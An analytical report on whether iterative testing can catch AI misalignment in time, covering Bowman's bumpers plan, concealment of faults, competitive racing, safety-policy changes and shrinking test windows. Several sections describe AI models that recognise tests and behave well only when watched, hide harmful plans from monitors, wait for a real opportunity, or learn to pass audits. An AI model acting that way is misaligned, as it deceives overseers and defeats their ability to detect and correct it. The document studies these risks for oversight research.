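Bowman's plan depends on the third premise, that people notice misalignment. He named it after the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, because a developer that cannot get alignment right the first time can still succeed if enough safeguards catch its errors. He proposes testing and retraining a model repeatedly. He bets that after a reasonably small number of rounds the developer will probably reach a model that shows no more warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

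Bowman expects half a dozen detection methods, each built to a professional standard, to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early AGI, meaning a system about as capable as a human expert. He thinks no single method is reliable enough alone. Some methods examine the model's internal workings, and others put it in unusual situations or monitor it after release. If six checks each missed a fault half the time and were completely independent, all six would miss it once in 64 cases.

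To get past all the checks, a model would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal processing that researchers can read. It would have to do this even while testers altered its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many fake ones, with little room for unwritten reasoning and with people regularly checking its work.

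Bowman cites an Anthropic trial as evidence that detection is tractable. In the trial, several independent methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not easily show. He also wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before deployment clearly could not have caught. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic would have known about a fault that no test could catch only if the fault had already caused visible trouble.

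Developers can test whether the checks work. Bowman suggests giving a team full knowledge of the checks and asking it to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a small fraction of the ways a model could be misaligned.

Wentworth objects that developers may remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while the product gets worse. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones rated highly. This removes the faults that raters notice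 and favours any that they consistently overlook. It can happen even if the model is not cunning or very capable.

Bowman's plan partly addresses this by having developers look for the cause of a warning sign rather than train against the first symptom. If they find and replace a badly designed reward, they have reason to expect the fault to disappear even in situations they didn't test. The plan helps less when they cannot find the cause and have to keep adjusting the training until the sign goes away.

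### When a fault becomes rarer

Suppose that a fault appears in 5% of a weak model's runs and that its developers test it 100 times. The chance that they see the fault at least once is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99.

They retrain the model and later build a stronger one, in which the fault appears in only 0.1% of test runs. If they run the same number of tests, their chance of seeing it is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10.

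The stronger model therefore passes with no sign of the fault nine times out of ten. The developers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 59 for the weaker model. A hundred clean runs are good evidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3% of runs.

Now suppose they do run enough tests to measure the 0.1%. They may have repaired most of the fault, so that the model misbehaves in only 0.1% of real uses too. Or the model may have learned to recognise tests. If it still misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises 98% of tests and behaves well in those, the rate in testing is 0.02 × 0.05, which is also 0.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same results. In 10,000 real uses, however, the repaired model would misbehave about 10 times and the one that recognises tests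 about 500.

The best way to tell whether a model has been repaired or is concealing its fault is to examine a sample of real uses closely. A repaired model has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 uses without a fault, compared with about 0.6% for a concealing model, so a clean sample would multiply the odds in favour of repair by about 150. This is a good argument for OpenAI's approach, since only deployment of some kind can provide such a sample. The test works only if an occasional failure is tolerable in those uses and reviewers can recognise the fault. In Wentworth's version of concealment, training has made the fault hard for people to see, so the same reviewers would miss it in real use too.

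### A system that waits

A misaligned system might behave well until misbehaviour would succeed. It would have no reason to show its aims in minor ways before then, because an early attempt would fail and its developers would retrain it. It would then show almost no faults in tests and in nearly all real uses, including the sample of 100, so developers would get no gradual warnings.

Christiano thinks AI systems are unlikely to hide their abilities, because developers constantly reward impressive work and training therefore selects strongly against holding back. Before any AI can design molecular machines, people should have seen AI do something slightly less impressive. But a system could perform as well as it can and still hide its motives. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead a system to behave well in training, because good behaviour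 preserves its influence.

His better reply is that researchers can study deception in advance by training weak models to deceive and seeing which methods expose them. The first systems to attempt deception without such training would probably be bad at it, so developers might catch some of them. Bowman similarly thinks that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm happens, though perhaps only after deployment. A system waiting for a chance to cause harm has to recognise a real one, and testers can stage thousands of fake ones. They can also look for signs of the plan inside the model, which doesn't require it to misbehave.

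Bowman limits this claim to systems that are not substantially superhuman. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long AI systems remain willing to deceive their developers but not good enough at it to escape every check. Continuous progress makes such a period likely, but if progress is also fast, it could end before developers have tested more than one or two such models.

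### Do the lessons carry over?

OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* is more pessimistic. It predicts that developers will make the first critical attempt with fragile early methods because the simple, robust ones take decades to find.

Christiano replies that developers don't need to leap from weak systems to strong ones and can keep training for alignment as capability gradually increases. He compares this to animal breeding. He thinks that humans carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human abilities, and that the breeding might fail only far beyond that range. Bowman likewise expects early AGI to differ from the models of 2025 more in degree than in kind, so that similar methods could align it.

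For later systems, Bowman wants to rely on early AGI systems to do much of the safety research. People would then have to judge whether that research was good. Christiano thinks they could, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Wentworth's counterexample is a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the procedure is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and testing the recipe himself would mean handling explosives on one adviser's instructions.

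Much AI research is easier to check than this. If an AI proposes a new way to detect reward hacking, people can try it on models they know to be reward hackers. But some results would be claims that a more capable successor is safe, and the only direct test may be to deploy it. Christiano's point about checking therefore helps most while people still oversee systems not much more capable than themselves.

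### Someone has to act

Even a clear warning gives developers no extra time if they and their governments carry on as before. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares describes the Covid-19 pandemic as a practice run. In early 2021 he urged people to press governments to take biological risks seriously, for example by banning gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He reported that these efforts had achieved "approximately nothing". Yet this should have been much easier than restraining AI, because the pandemic had killed millions of people and, by his account, only a handful of researchers had an interest in continuing the work, whereas enormous economic forces favour rapid AI development.

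Readers replied that one failure is weak evidence. Governments responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they dealt with the Y2K bug and set up asteroid tracking before either had caused a disaster. One commenter suggested that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing, which could give safety researchers a couple of years. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of those earlier problems. Soares's example shows that a catastrophe is not always enough to change policy, but the counterexamples make it hard to conclude that warnings about AI will fail.

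The type of warning probably matters. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that people would be convinced if they caught a capable model subverting its security in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. Incidents with a more innocent explanation would be less convincing. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that several past warnings had little effect because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. This is a problem for the optimistic case, since the earliest signs, which leave the most time, are also the easiest to explain away. *Preparing for a warning shot* nevertheless finds it less plausible than it used to be that no warning would come, and recommends deciding in advance how to respond to ambiguous warnings.

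Christiano expects no agreed "fire alarm" before AI poses a serious risk, and thinks the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

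Bowman's plan depends on institutions too. Experts will have to judge which ambiguous signs deserve a response, and Bowman says these judgements must take account of what competitors are doing. It makes sense for a developer to investigate more signs, and in more depth, if it has good reason to believe that others are not already taking much greater risks. If the investigation shows that alignment is slow and expensive, the plan works only if competitors and regulators give the developer the time it needs.

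## Whether competition makes developers accept more risk

The race model assumes that a developer with a close rival takes fewer precautions. Few researchers have tested whether people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a game in which two companies race to develop a technology.

### An experiment on racing

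Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each participant played the role of a company, and a stranger played its competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. An unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe development.

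The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

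Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they would race. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their gambling choices did not predict how they raced. The researchers later added a condition with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64%.

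The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the paper's statistical models, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a participant who would choose it half the time after a safe move by the rival, that means choosing it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a participant was behind. This was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafely, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafely again, perhaps because unsafe play had put them ahead. In the analysis the researchers had registered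 in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, even the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

The payoffs explain much of this behaviour. The rules imply an average race of nine rounds, and in a race of exactly that length a player's expected earnings, in units, would be:

| How the player and the rival behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
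|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the highest risk level, two players who always choose unsafe development earn about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both stay safe. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a safe rival wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to take slightly more risk than the other. Real AI companies probably have a weaker incentive to do this, because a company that finishes second can still sell its product.

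Participants in the game were also individuals playing for a few pounds, with no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about. A company might be less cautious than they were, because a misaligned AI system could harm people who had no part in the decision to deploy it, whereas a player's setback hurt only that player.

A more serious limitation is that every participant had a rival, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not measure whether competition increased unsafe play. They found some evidence that people who are already competing match each other's recklessness. They acknowledge that they had no comparison group developing the technology alone, and that their main findings came from unplanned analyses.

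### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

The experts rated competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, they gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to about 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount, but only to 12%. The experts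 may think competition is comparatively easy to restrain, although Saeri and colleagues point out that high estimates have more room to fall.

These numbers reflect experts' judgments of harm and don't measure how developers behave. The researchers' definition already stated that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and the experts judged how much harm would follow. They rated only risks in their own fields, which they may be unusually worried about. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

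Some experts did explain the mechanism, citing race pressure and the advantages of moving first. According to Saeri and colleagues, a developer that slows down bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written safety policies are more direct evidence, because they record what each company promised and what it later changed. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it did not yet have the safeguards those models required.

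Under that version, Anthropic had to test for dangerous capabilities every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The tests also had to include a safety buffer, so that they gave a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

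The warning range was wider than the gap between tests, so at least one test would fall within it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 60, in arbitrary units. The tests then have to give a warning from 10 onwards, a sixth of that level. If Anthropic tests the model at 9 and finds nothing, the next test comes at four times that compute, 36, and triggers the warning well before 60. If the tests were eight times apart, the next one would come at 72, after the model had become dangerous.

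In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also replaced the fixed buffer with forecasts of whether a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. These changes gave the company more discretion, but they are weak evidence of competitive pressure, because taking more time over tests can also improve them.

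From the start, Anthropic's policy also allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, its policy no longer requires it to stop. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also cited slow progress by governments and the difficulty of telling from tests whether a model had become dangerous. It promised instead to publish its safety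 plans and regular reports on risk.

This is strong evidence that competition changed what a developer was willing to promise, since Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. It does not show that the company then tested any model less thoroughly. A company can drop a promise to pause and still pause, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their work later in 2026.

OpenAI had adopted a similar provision in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its document on safeguards against severe harm. The provision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than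 the other developer's. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

If two companies each reserve the right to relax their standards when the other does, one company's lapse can lower the standards of both. The same matching appeared in the racing experiment. OpenAI's conditions make it harder for a rumour about a rival to trigger this, but OpenAI itself decides whether those conditions are met.

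Companies can also fail to carry out a promise without formally withdrawing it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than humans. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1–2%. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) studies Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and argues that competition can leave ethical oversight formally in place while taking away its influence. It says reviewers get less time and lack the authority to stop a release.

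Frimpong's explanation is plausible, but his study cannot show that competition is the cause. He used public documents about four companies that all face intense competition, and did not compare them with any company under less pressure.

### When competition rewards alignment

Competing developers can copy good practices as well as bad ones, and supporters of this idea call the copying of good practices a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first safety policy. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both pledged to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

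Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has already improved alignment, because pressure to release new models gave companies a powerful incentive to build better tools for finding misalignment. His main example is Petri, an automated auditing tool. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. Another model scores the tested model's behavior.

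Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that this gave researchers their first measure that they could improve step by step. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress.

Customers give developers some incentive to correct misalignment. A business that lets an AI agent read its email and move its money has good reason to choose one that does not deceive it. Developers normally lose sales only over faults that customers notice, but if outsiders can run the same automated audit on every company's models, developers can also lose sales over faults that would never have surfaced in a customer's ordinary work.

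Rinehart shows that alignment improved during a period of intense competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. He makes an exception for Elon Musk's company xAI, although it was competing in the same market. A falling score might also partly mean that models have learned to pass the audit, which Bowman warned could happen with repeated testing.

Writing in April 2026, before that summer's incidents, Rinehart admitted that the improvement might not continue as models became more powerful, but he still opposed stopping. He drew on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a developer that stops gives up the knowledge it needs to manage the danger. The argument is persuasive as long as the mistakes are small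 enough to survive and developers use what they learn before releasing the next model.

### What departing staff describe

Leike gave a very different account when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The two statements are compatible, because alignment methods can improve while a company gives them less priority than they need.

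Many others have left since. Gizmodo lists departures from OpenAI, including Miles Brundage in 2024 and, in 2026, Josh Achiam and the safety chief Johannes Heidecke. People leave companies for many reasons, so it is easy to read too much into such a list. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week in February, and presented ethical concerns as the common reason. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, did not specify why he was leaving and wrote only of how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the potential for ChatGPT to manipulate its users. Neither departure is much evidence about whether companies cut short their search for misalignment.

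David Robinson's testimony is more relevant. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning in autumn 2026, he wrote in the Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He objected to OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment.

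Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety or running a nuclear reactor. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes his essay at length, he is not especially worried about human extinction. His criticism therefore does not depend on the most pessimistic forecasts.

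But Robinson, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, mainly blames OpenAI's culture. He describes people who succeeded through extreme confidence and assume they can solve problems "as they arise". A company with that culture might be careless even without a rival. Competition could still be part of the cause if it favours companies that hire confident people and release products quickly, but his account does not separate the effects of culture and competition.

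There is more direct evidence that OpenAI reacts to Anthropic's moves. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI set one of its models to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps by the end of 2026, and the sales could value them in the trillions of dollars. This shows pressure to demonstrate capability, but not that anyone skipped a safety test to do so.

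OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These measures are relevant but do not address his claim that the company lacks people with experience in other dangerous industries. Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, called that criticism "substantial and correct". He thought that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

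Brundage went further and said he regretted helping to popularise the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from real use what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects to releasing a system with faults they already know about, because that speeds up the release without teaching anyone much. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. He argued that if developers have now learned that scaling much further is too dangerous, they learned it by deploying. Both could be right, since iterative deployment may be a poor policy for strong models even if developers learned a great deal from it about weak ones.

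Resignations are a biased sample, because satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. Some sceptics also suspect that the companies have financial reasons for talking about slowing down, but that suspicion applies less to employees who give up well-paid jobs. Robinson was also unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches. His testimony is good evidence that the company moved faster than some of its safety staff thought wise, but only indirect evidence of why.

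### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Other industries have longer records of how time pressure affects safety checks. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market.

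The size of the effect in the original paper is unreliable. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction later the same year. But in 2012, Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may interfere with discussion late in a review.

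These studies support one step of the argument about AI, which is that a deadline can make checking less reliable even if nobody lowers the official standard. In the earlier calculation, this means pressure can reduce the chance that a correction cycle finds a fault, as well as the number of cycles.

The findings on FDA drug reviews are weaker evidence about competition. Congress and the FDA set the deadlines, and no rival regulator was trying to approve drugs faster. The FDA also judges products made by others, while AI companies mostly judge their own and would gain from an early release. That could put AI companies under stronger pressure, but they are also free to move a launch date. The researchers could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so reviews that ran up to the deadline may have involved drugs that were harder to assess.

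### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

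In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that years of pressure had changed what everyone involved regarded as normal. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly gambled under pressure to keep to the schedule. In her account, they largely followed NASA's rules.

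Her account suggests that developers could accept more risk without deciding to. A company might find a small fault in one model, release it without serious harm, and treat the same fault in the next model as familiar. Its staff could then honestly deny that competition had made them less careful. Her account also complicates the argument that gradual warning signs leave time to correct, because a warning sign that does no harm can reassure people when it should alarm them. Brundage describes a similar danger in complaining about companies that release systems with known faults.

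The comparison is weakest on competition, because NASA was under pressure to deliver the frequent flights it had promised, but no other organisation was about to overtake it with its own shuttle. Challenger is also a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure correct a fault in time. And NASA could recover its boosters after a flight and inspect the damaged seals, while an AI developer that has grown used to a fault may have no visible damage to examine.

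## How much time there is between building a model and using it

Carpenter could study drug reviews because the FDA recorded when each one began and ended. AI developers seldom publish such dates for their safety tests, so most evidence on testing times comes from the companies' own statements and from testers who talk to reporters, often anonymously.

### Testing times on record

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. Two years later, testers had only days to examine its new model o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the testing was less thorough and short of resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers,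 2025) draws the same contrast between months and days.

The drop is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI's six months included retraining GPT-4 to remove faults, while the days for o3 refer only to how long some testers had with the model. OpenAI may have run its own tests for longer. But a long test can find things that a short one would miss. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

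OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for tests that consist of many repeated runs. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs, on average, once in 1,000 runs. At 100 runs a day, that takes 30 days. In five days, the tester would complete only 500 runs and have a 39% chance of seeing the fault. If automation raises the rate to 1,000 runs a day, the full 3,000 runs take three days. Automation helps much less when nobody knows yet what to look for.

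OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. But a correction cycle is supposed to end by checking the changed system, and a test on a checkpoint cannot catch a fault that later training introduces.

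In July 2026 the complaint came up again, this time about several companies. Some testers told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or the models. Outside evaluators also often share one connection to a model, with capped use, so they can't run large tests in the days they have. This weakens OpenAI's answer for outside evaluators, because an automated test can't send more requests than the developer allows.

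Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." Good tests are also becoming expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that to make one cybersecurity test harder, he would have to buy details of unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

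A few developers have released models without publishing any safety test results at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published the first safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing it, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after launch. A company may test a model without publishing the results, so these cases are only weak evidence of how long developers spent testing.

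| Model or group of models | Time for testing, or what the developer published | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months, including retraining | Documented: OpenAI's own statement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Safety report about three weeks after first release | Documented: publication dates |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No system card at release | Documented: OpenAI's own statement |
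| o3 (April 2025) | Days, for some testers | Anonymous accounts in the Financial Times, by way of The Decoder |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Safety report more than a month after release | Documented: publication dates |
| Frontier models of several companies (July 2026) | In some cases days instead of weeks | Anonymous accounts in Axios |

These entries do not form a series, because they cover different companies, mix a developer's own work with the access it gave to outsiders, and leave out most of the models released in these years. The anonymous accounts from 2025 and 2026 agree, so some tests probably were short, but the accounts don't show how long the typical test lasted or whether it has shrunk steadily. To show that, developers would have to state for each model when testing began, which version they tested, how many people and how much computing power they used, and when they first put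 the model to work.

A company can spend a reasonable number of days testing a model and still omit the slowest and most informative tests. OpenAI had committed to training models further on specialised data to test how much they could help a determined attacker. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only for older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o.

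### How often new models appear

The time between releases is easier to measure because release dates are public. The table shows the days between releases in OpenAI's main GPT series and Anthropic's Opus series from August 2025 to September 2026.

| Developer | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.1 (12 November) | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 29 |
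| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra (3 September), with three releases in between | 210, or about 53 per release |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025) to Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 111 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (22 September), with three releases in between | 229, or about 57 per release |

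Over the whole period, OpenAI released a new model every 56 days on average and Anthropic every 69. Anthropic's pace clearly increased. It also released top models outside the Opus series, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which appeared three weeks before Opus 5.5. The faster pace may not last, since Mathur reported that Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January.

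Faster releases put pressure on safety testing even when the official testing period stays the same. Companies can test one model while they finish another, so the testing period can be longer than the gap between releases. If each test takes twelve weeks, a company that releases a model every sixteen weeks has 0.75 models in testing at any time, on average. If it starts releasing one every eight weeks, that average rises to 1.5. The safety team then has twice as many models to test, and each gets half as much attention unless the team grows or its tools improve.

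Testers can also reuse much of their earlier work when successive releases differ very little. How much new testing a release needs depends on how much the model has changed, and the version number is a poor guide to that.

### Version numbers and measured gains

Companies choose their own version numbers, partly for marketing. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is an independent measure that combines results from many tests of ability into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in its June 2024 version and 134.3 in its October version, although Anthropic did not change the number. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also under an unchanged name, gained only about 0.6 points between December 2024 and February 2025. Small differences like these are uncertain. Epoch's range for the October Claude version is about 130 to 139, so the true gain could have been anything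 from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

The steps between whole version numbers are also unequal. The index rose by about 24 points from GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-5 (150), and by another 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (167). The second step was smaller but took 392 days instead of 877, so OpenAI's rate of progress rose from about 10 points a year to about 16. OpenAI was also releasing models more often and in smaller steps, with the 17 points spread over seven releases at an average of less than two and a half each.

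In principle, small steps make correction easier, because a fault that appears after a small change is easier to trace. But equal gains on the index don't necessarily mean equal increases in danger. A model could improve by only two points and still gain a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a test environment.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures of capability that progress had sped up since 2023 rather than following a single straight trend. Two separate trends fitted the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch warns that other curves fit individual measures about as well.

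It was harder to tell from released models whether progress sped up again in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend but well within the range of error. At an 80% success rate, it was on the trend or only slightly above it.

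### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders who look only at released models cannot see what a company has already built. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

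*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's description of the information it received from Anthropic. This included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used that compute. METR also had staff surveys, counts of code written, records of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of data requests.

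METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR also drew on the interviews and the confidential data for its overall judgement, which it put more cautiously. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

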